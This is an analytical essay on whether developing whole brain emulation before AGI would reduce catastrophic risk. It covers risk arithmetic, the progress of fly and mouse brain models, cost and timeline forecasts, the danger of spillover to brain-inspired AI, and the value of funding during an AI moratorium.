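An emulation stage helps only if it makes the later transition to AGI safer by more than the risk that emulation adds. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe if AGI comes first, $e$ the risk from the transition to emulation, and $a$ the risk from the later transition to AGI among worlds that survive emulation. The total risk with emulation first is

$$1-(1-e)(1-a)$$

This is smaller than $p$ only if

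$$a < \frac{p-e}{1-e}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI would carry a 20 percent risk if it came first and that emulation carries a 5 percent risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if the later transition to AGI carries a risk below about 15.8 percent, so the emulations would have to reduce the risk from AGI by about a fifth just to offset the risk of creating them. If emulation carried a 10 percent risk, the later risk would have to be below 11.1 percent. At 20 percent, developing emulation first would not be safer even if the later transition carried no risk.

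The result also depends on how dangerous AGI is to begin with. If AGI would carry a 50 percent risk when it came first, emulation with a 5 percent risk would be worthwhile as long as it brought the later AGI risk below 47.4 percent, a reduction of only about a twentieth. This agrees with Bostrom's view, cited in *Superintelligence 27*, that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about solving the AI control problem. An optimist who puts the risk from AGI at 4 percent should reject an emulation transition that carries a 5 percent risk.

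The calculation treats the period between the two transitions as safe, which it may not be. Scientific American notes that if ems all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill them all. If war, competition or tampering with minds added another 3 percent risk during this period, the later risk in the first example would have to be below 13.2 percent instead of 15.8 percent.

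The two risks are probably also connected. A world that barely kept control of its emulations might hand the design of AGI to people whose values had changed unnoticed. It would have survived the first transition but would enter the second in worse condition than today's world. On the other hand, a project that had spent ten years testing emulations and correcting several faults would have practised on minds far easier to understand than an AGI. The comparison also assumes that a world that had safely built AGI could later introduce emulations without much danger. This seems reasonable, since AGI could help manage them.

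Hanson expects a long interval between the first emulations and more advanced AI. He assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive, and that the emulation economy will double many times before AI catches up. He also thinks AI would then be very unlikely to improve explosively in one place and take over the world. He published this in 2016, and the progress of trained networks since then has made a long interval much less likely. If the interval is short, competition would have less time to erode the emulations' values, but the emulations would also have less time to work on safety.

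### Slow emulations or a long lead

The two main safety arguments for emulation can't both hold in full at the same time, because they depend on opposite assumptions about speed. The argument from cost is that early emulations would be few and run at about human speed, so people could correct them before they mattered. The argument from a long lead is that they would run at a thousand times human speed and do millennia of research before any rival caught up.

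At five times human speed, roughly the limit on current chips according to djbinder's memo, a four-year lead would give an emulation a useful 20 years of experience. Biological overseers would still have time for about four year-long rounds of correction. At 1/120 of natural speed, like the Fudan simulation, the same lead would give an emulation only 12 days of experience. At a thousand times human speed, it would give 4,000 years. Emulations would then gain a year of experience every nine hours, so a fault that took a year of experience to develop would appear and start doing damage overnight.

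A project also could not easily get the benefits of slow emulations first and fast ones later. Suppose emulations started at five times human speed and their speed doubled every two years, which is generous, since speeds above a hundred times human speed would require new kinds of chips. They would take about 15 years to reach a thousand times human speed. A rival that started four years behind would by then have had its own emulations for 11 years. The project's lead would have run out during the slow period that gave people time to correct the emulations.

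A dozen emulations running at a thousand times human speed would do 12,000 person-years of work every calendar year, as much as a large research organisation. A project that ran only a dozen in order to combine the arguments would therefore still have to restrict what they worked on and who received the results to keep their influence small, and keep doing so however valuable the results became.

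## Whether emulation could come first, and what trying would cost

Emulated researchers can make AGI safer only if they exist before it, or soon enough afterwards to affect what people do with it. Neuroscientists have got furthest with worms and flies, but even their models of these animals fall well short of emulations.

### Worms, flies and mice

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is a model of the worm *C. elegans* called BAAIWorm. It reproduces the worm's basic movements. But its connections never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

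A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's whole brain, based on a wiring map that other scientists had spent five years digitising. According to Asimov Press, they fed an artificial sugar signal into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming.

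Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little biology this took. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold, resting voltage, time constant and signal delay. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign for connections that suppress firing, the strength of the connection is

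$$W_{ij} = c\,A_{ij}$$

They chose the constant $c$ by trial and error and used the same value for the whole brain. Ten synapses therefore always count for twice as much as five, even if the five are much stronger in a living fly. The strengths also stay fixed, so the model fly can't remember where it found the sugar.

The model probably works as well as it does because flies' brains are so alike. Mineault notes that wiring largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies is therefore weak evidence that a wiring map and uniform neurons would work well for a human brain.

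In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The brain model builds on Shiu's. The new part is the link between brain and body, which Eon had not released, so outsiders can't tell how much of the simulated fly's behaviour comes from the brain model. If the linking software generates the walking movements, for example, the brain model may only have to trigger them.

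A newer map from the Janelia research campus should make that link easier to build. It covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. In September 2026, enthusiasts used the map to make virtual flies that appeared to play video games, steer a robot and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run the whole loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, was trained on one song, can't play others and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the map or adjust the map's connections until the fly does the task. In those cases the fly's performance comes mostly from the training, and a quite different wiring map might have worked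 equally well.

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, though the cost is falling. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a map would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons writes in an Asimov Press essay that three advances could cut these figures to about five years and $100 million. Researchers can now swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so they can use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. They can also tag each neuron with its own colour and use software to proofread the tracing.

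A brain map would still not be an emulation. One scientist quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT says there is no consensus on how good a copy would have to be to count as one. Another, Davy Deng, thinks the most promising path to emulation starts with a small worm.

### Forecasts for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues, whose 2025 report on the field Schons helped to write, also want to start with small animals. They would combine complete wiring maps of these animals with recordings of the same animals' brain activity to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour. Modellers could then use a scan to infer how human neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this inference necessary because physical and ethical limits will probably always rule out recording every cell in a human brain. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation.

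In his Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, if emulation first works in an animal with fewer than a million neurons. A human brain could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the 2090s. He expects AI to help a great deal with some steps but doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the work can be done.

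Even this may be too hopeful. djbinder, who wrote the memo, points out that Schons seems to have in mind a generic brain with fixed connections, not one that can learn and copies a particular person. Sandberg's 2014 model gave a median date of 2064. The earliest date comes from the AI researcher known as davidad. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he described his plan as the first he had seen that might, with unlimited funding, produce human emulations before 2040.

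| Forecaster | Emulation of | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | A mouse | About 2028 | The company's own plan |
| Schons | A mouse | 2030s | Success in a smaller animal first |
| davidad | A human | Before 2040 | Unlimited funding |
| Schons | A human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |
| djbinder | A human | A year or more after AGI | AI does the intellectual work |

Whether emulation comes first also depends on when AGI arrives. For any date $t$, emulation can come first only if it arrives by $t$ or AGI arrives after $t$. Therefore

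$$P(\text{emulation first}) \le P(\text{emulation by } t) + P(\text{AGI after } t)$$

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Someone who gave AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2046, and emulation a 5 percent chance, could not consistently put the chance of emulation first above 15 percent. With only even odds of AGI by 2046, the limit rises to 55 percent. The case for emulation first therefore relies mostly on AGI being late, whether because AI research stalls or because governments hold it back.

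According to the memo, spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation forward considerably, but such spending is unlikely before AGI.

### Why emulation might trail AGI by a year

If AGI comes first, it could help finish emulation. A very capable AI could design the experiments and trace neurons through the images almost for free, but it couldn't make living cells grow faster. The memo describes the steps that would remain.

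The functional model comes first. Researchers would need at least one batch of laboratory-grown neurons to derive its rules and another to check them. That takes three to six months if computer simulations of molecules can replace most experiments, and six to twelve if they can't. Next, researchers would scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with that of living mice, which takes two to four months. Scanning a person takes another two to four months. The order matters because a mouse emulation needs at least a draft of the functional model, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method has worked on a mouse.

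These steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder thinks about six months is possible if nearly everything goes right and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year realistic. A cautious team might also want to emulate monkeys first, and checking an emulation's long-term behaviour would be especially slow.

Failures would add more time. If each of the three steps had a 70 percent chance of working on the first attempt, all three would work first time in only 34 percent of cases. If a failed step had to start again, the expected total, using the middle of each range, would rise from 13.5 months to about 19.

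The human scan may be the hardest step to fit into this schedule. The memo calculates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't quite exist yet, and that a scan lasting two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000. The world makes a few hundred similar research microscopes a year. For the scan to start on time, factories would have to begin making the microscopes well before the mouse results came in, even though a failed test could still change what they needed to detect.

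If the time horizon of the best AI models kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold during a year's wait for the first emulation. Emulations could still be useful, but they would arrive after many of the decisions people had hoped they would help with.

### How partial success could help AI developers

A project that never produced an emulation could still make the world more dangerous by giving AI developers useful parts of the brain's design. For this reason, some people who would welcome a finished emulation oppose research towards one. They think that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem does harm, and that most projects will end up in that range.

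They first argue that researchers will probably have an accurate model of one type of neuron, or one patch of cortex, long before they have a whole brain, because some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record and model than others. It seems impractical to avoid this by copying the brain without understanding it, because researchers have to test their methods on small pieces of brain, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. Publishing nothing until the emulation worked also seems impractical, because a secret project would need thousands of staff, and some would eventually take what they knew to other employers.

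The argument also depends on some of these pieces making AI more capable. Critics of emulation research imagine someone enlarging an emulated patch of mouse cortex far beyond the size of any animal's and training it like any other network. One reply is that neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so another map would add little. A map also shows a brain at a single moment, not how it learns. AI developers can record every signal inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. These replies work well for mapping alone but poorly for the functional model, which needs the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and those rules are part of how the brain learns.

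Someone would then have to exploit the discovery, and people are trying. Flourish, a company that has raised about $500 million, employs a neuroscientist who wants to collect brain data to find the brain's core algorithm. Sceptics answer that AI has taken little from neuroscience in recent years, and that AI companies are improving their models quickly without any help from the brain. The critics agree with the first point, but say the reason is that neuroscientists haven't yet learned enough to be useful to AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* also suggests that an early AGI might make the worry moot.

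Supporters of emulation can't rely too heavily on that last reply. If an emulated person would be valuable because the brain can do something that AI still can't, AI developers would want to know how the brain does it. Spillover would matter less if AI could already do everything the brain can, but emulation would then matter less too.

The most worrying premise is that a model of the brain would become useful before it became humane. When researchers can't measure some part of the brain, they may train a network to fill the gap. Training can easily produce something that works, but it has no particular tendency to reproduce what a person's brain does. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift, because it learns in an inhuman way. In the discussion of davidad's plan, Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a similar worry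 that a large network trained to predict brain activity might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working quite differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations.

If decency depends on particular parts of the brain, some AI safety researchers want to study those parts first. They think innate drives, including whatever makes people care about one another, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons outside the cortex. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all at that rate would take centuries. A wiring map could show which groups to study first, and might reveal how compassion works without revealing much about how people learn. This seems more promising than emulation research in general, though a map of the whole brain would also include the cortex.

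Finally, the argument relies on the premise that speeding up AI makes it more dangerous. A small speedup from emulation research matters little if AI is advancing rapidly anyway. It would matter much more during a pause in AI development, because emulation research could legally continue and uncover some of the principles the pause was meant to keep out of use.

### Whether better probes would favour emulation

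Eth accepts that brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous outcome but still wants to speed up emulation. He expects the first emulations to leave some room for error, since brains tolerate small disturbances and psychiatrists already know many signs of trouble. Fast emulations could also give an AI system far more feedback about human values than biological people could in the same time.

He proposes developing the tiny probes that he thinks emulation needs, which would record what happens inside synapses in a living brain. Better probes would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, which might manage without them because its designers can invent a substitute for any part of the brain they don't understand. He sees a danger that neuroscience will advance while the probes lag behind.

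Eth admits that probes would also help brain-inspired AI arrive before other kinds of AGI. He thinks this effect is smaller than their effect on whether emulation arrives before brain-inspired AI, because those two need similar knowledge and so would probably arrive close together, which makes a small speed-up more likely to change their order. If the gap between their arrival dates averages zero with a standard deviation of five years, moving emulation forward by two years relative to brain-inspired AI would change which came first about 16 percent of the time. If the gap between brain-inspired AI and other AGI also averages zero but has a standard deviation of 20 years, moving brain-inspired AI forward by two years relative to other AGI would change their order only about 4 percent of the time.

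This reasoning was more convincing in 2017. Trained networks are now so far ahead that a two-year push would probably not put emulation first. Probes that recorded living synapses would also help reveal the brain's learning rules, which the critics least want AI developers to have. Eth's proposal is safest if those rules consist of many details that only an emulation could use, and most dangerous if they reduce to a few principles that any network could use.

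### A day's acceleration

The memo tries to estimate how much a $100 million emulation programme would speed up AI. It multiplies neuroscience's share of progress in AI by the programme's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. The central estimates are 3 percent and 7 percent:

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The low and high estimates are about 0.2 and 4 days. The 3 percent figure reflects how little neuroscience has contributed to recent AI. djbinder also supposes a 20 percent chance per decade of a single large discovery that brings AI forward by five years. That averages one year gained per decade, or 10 percent, which the high estimate uses.

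The calculation assumes that money spent on emulation helps AI no more than other spending on relevant neuroscience. Critics of emulation research disagree, because they think emulation projects aim at exactly the knowledge that AI developers lack. If such a project were ten times as likely as ordinary neuroscience to make the large discovery, the expected acceleration would be about 26 days instead of 2.6. These figures average over very different outcomes, since most projects would have no effect and a few might bring AGI forward by years.

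A $100 million programme would not produce a human emulation either. Schons's range for a human brain includes $30 billion. If the effect on AGI's arrival grew in proportion to spending, a programme of that size would bring AGI forward by about eight months at the memo's central estimate. Eight months is short compared with the decades such a programme would take, but it would count against emulation in a close race with AGI.

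### Adding spillover to the arithmetic

The earlier sum for two dangerous transitions assumed that anyone who pursued emulation would get it. A funder has to allow for failure. Let $f$ be the chance that a programme changes the outcome from AGI first to emulation first, and $g$ the chance that it leads to brain-inspired AI instead. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe if AGI comes first through trained networks, $E$ the combined risk of emulation and the AGI that follows it, and $b$ the risk from brain-inspired AI. The programme reduces the total risk only if

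$$f\,(p-E) > g\,(b-p)$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 percent and $b$ is 30 percent. If the transition to emulation carries a 5 percent risk and the later transition to AGI carries a 10 percent risk, $E$ is 14.5 percent. Achieving emulation first would then lower the risk by 5.5 percentage points, while brain-inspired AI would raise it by 10. To break even, the programme must be about 1.8 times as likely to succeed as to lead to brain-inspired AI.

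| Chance of emulation first | Chance of spillover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | No programme | 20.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 19.3% |

Someone who thinks, as the critics do, that the programme is much more likely to stall halfway than to finish should therefore not fund it, even if a finished emulation would be a great improvement. But the result depends heavily on $b$. Eth ranks brain-inspired AI low partly because it is messy, and today's trained networks are messy too. If brain-inspired AI carried a risk of 22 percent instead of 30, the programme would be worthwhile even if spillover were more than twice as likely as success. The calculation leaves out any general acceleration of AI, which would count against the programme.

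### Arguments for funding it anyway

Supporters of emulation sometimes call emulations "digital people" and argue that having many of them would make AGI less dangerous. Developers could ask a digital person to check an AI system's decisions far more often than they could ask a biological person. Companies would have less reason to build AGI if digital people could already do the work. Governments would also have learned to police large computers, because criminals who could copy themselves would be a problem even without AGI.

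These benefits depend on digital people being cheap. At the memo's estimated costs, employing biological people as checkers and giving them AI tools would be much cheaper. The argument is stronger if emulations arrive late, after years of falling computer prices, but by then AGI will probably have arrived. Cheap digital people would also increase the demand for chips and speed up the whole economy, including AI research. Some opponents also object that sadists could make many copies of a digital mind and torture them.

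Another argument for funding emulation is that its progress is relatively easy to judge. Ordinary scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, whereas there is no agreed test of whether an AGI will remain safe. Such comparisons would help a funder stop a failing programme early, and the knowledge already gained would remain.

davidad presented his plan at a 2023 workshop that Sandberg helped to organise for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. Its appeal was that it would make safety researchers faster instead of trying to slow AI down. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he works out the cost of the microscopes. A human brain and spinal cord, swollen to 11 times their normal size in each direction, would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about $10^{-14}$ cubic metres a second, so to finish in ten years, or about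 $3\times10^8$ seconds, the project would need

$$\frac{1.9}{10^{-14}\times 3\times10^{8}} \approx 600{,}000 \text{ microscopes}$$

At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion.

The memo's estimate for scanning is about $4 billion, mainly because it assumes that engineers can combine the best method of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes. Mass production could also cut davidad's figure. Sandberg suggests that the price of a microscope might fall by a fifth each time the number made doubles. At that rate, if manufacturers had already made 1,000 when the project began, the 600,000 microscopes would cost about $22 billion.

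Scanning with X-rays from particle accelerators would be cheaper still. davidad estimates that 300 beamlines, the stations where researchers use the X-rays, could scan a brain in ten years for about $3 billion if engineers made the method ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish the membrane proteins that a scan may have to record, so they would be enough only if software could infer the proteins from the size and shape of the synapses. davidad thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that these proteins will be an obstacle. Sandberg worries more about organisation, and fears that researchers will keep adjusting their simulations to fit the data without finding out what they have missed.

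With a billion dollars, davidad would first fund teams to label the proteins, build a dedicated beamline, grow small clusters of human neurons for testing and finish emulating *C. elegans*. These are sensible first steps because failure would cost little money and still be informative, but completing them would be the kind of partial success that the critics fear.

Schons originally hoped that emulation would help make AI safe. He writes in his Asimov Press essay that he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, and that he puts more weight on emulation's value for science and mental health research. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, thinks it could be important to study how to govern emulation but isn't sure that speeding up its development would be good overall. It shares Shulman's worry that emulation could entrench a tyranny.

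### What a moratorium would change

djbinder sees little chance that emulations could compete with AGI in an open race. The memo therefore looks at the most favourable case for funding, in which governments impose a worldwide moratorium on further AI development and use the time to build emulations. Money spent now would help only if it made the difference between finishing before the moratorium collapsed and finishing too late.

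Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, emulation takes $T$ months to build, and earlier funding saves $\Delta$ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is approximately

$$V = h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

If $h$ is tiny, the moratorium would have lasted anyway, and if $h$ is large, it collapses too soon for the saving to help. $V$ is greatest when $h = 1/T$, so that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the work. The memo takes $T$ as 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work. Even at best, the chance of making the difference is then

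$$V = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

djbinder uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. The memo multiplies this by a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10 percent chance that politics then allows a moratorium, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. The result is a reduction of three in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving about 25,000 of the people now alive, at $4,000 each. This would be a bargain by the standards of most public spending. The memo nevertheless judges $100 million to be probably not cost-effective as a way of reducing existential risk, though it thinks the first $10 million might be. Its figure leaves out any harm from bringing AGI forward by a day.

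In the model, the moratorium begins when AI is already good enough to help finish emulation in a year. If governments stopped AI development sooner, emulation might still be 20 years away, and early funding could save years instead of days. If $T$ is 240 months and the funding saves 24, the greatest chance that it makes the difference is about 4 percent. No one knows what saving 24 months would cost, but it would surely be far more than $100 million. Governments would also have to keep the resulting brain research secure for 20 years, instead of one, from anyone trying to build AGI in defiance of the moratorium.
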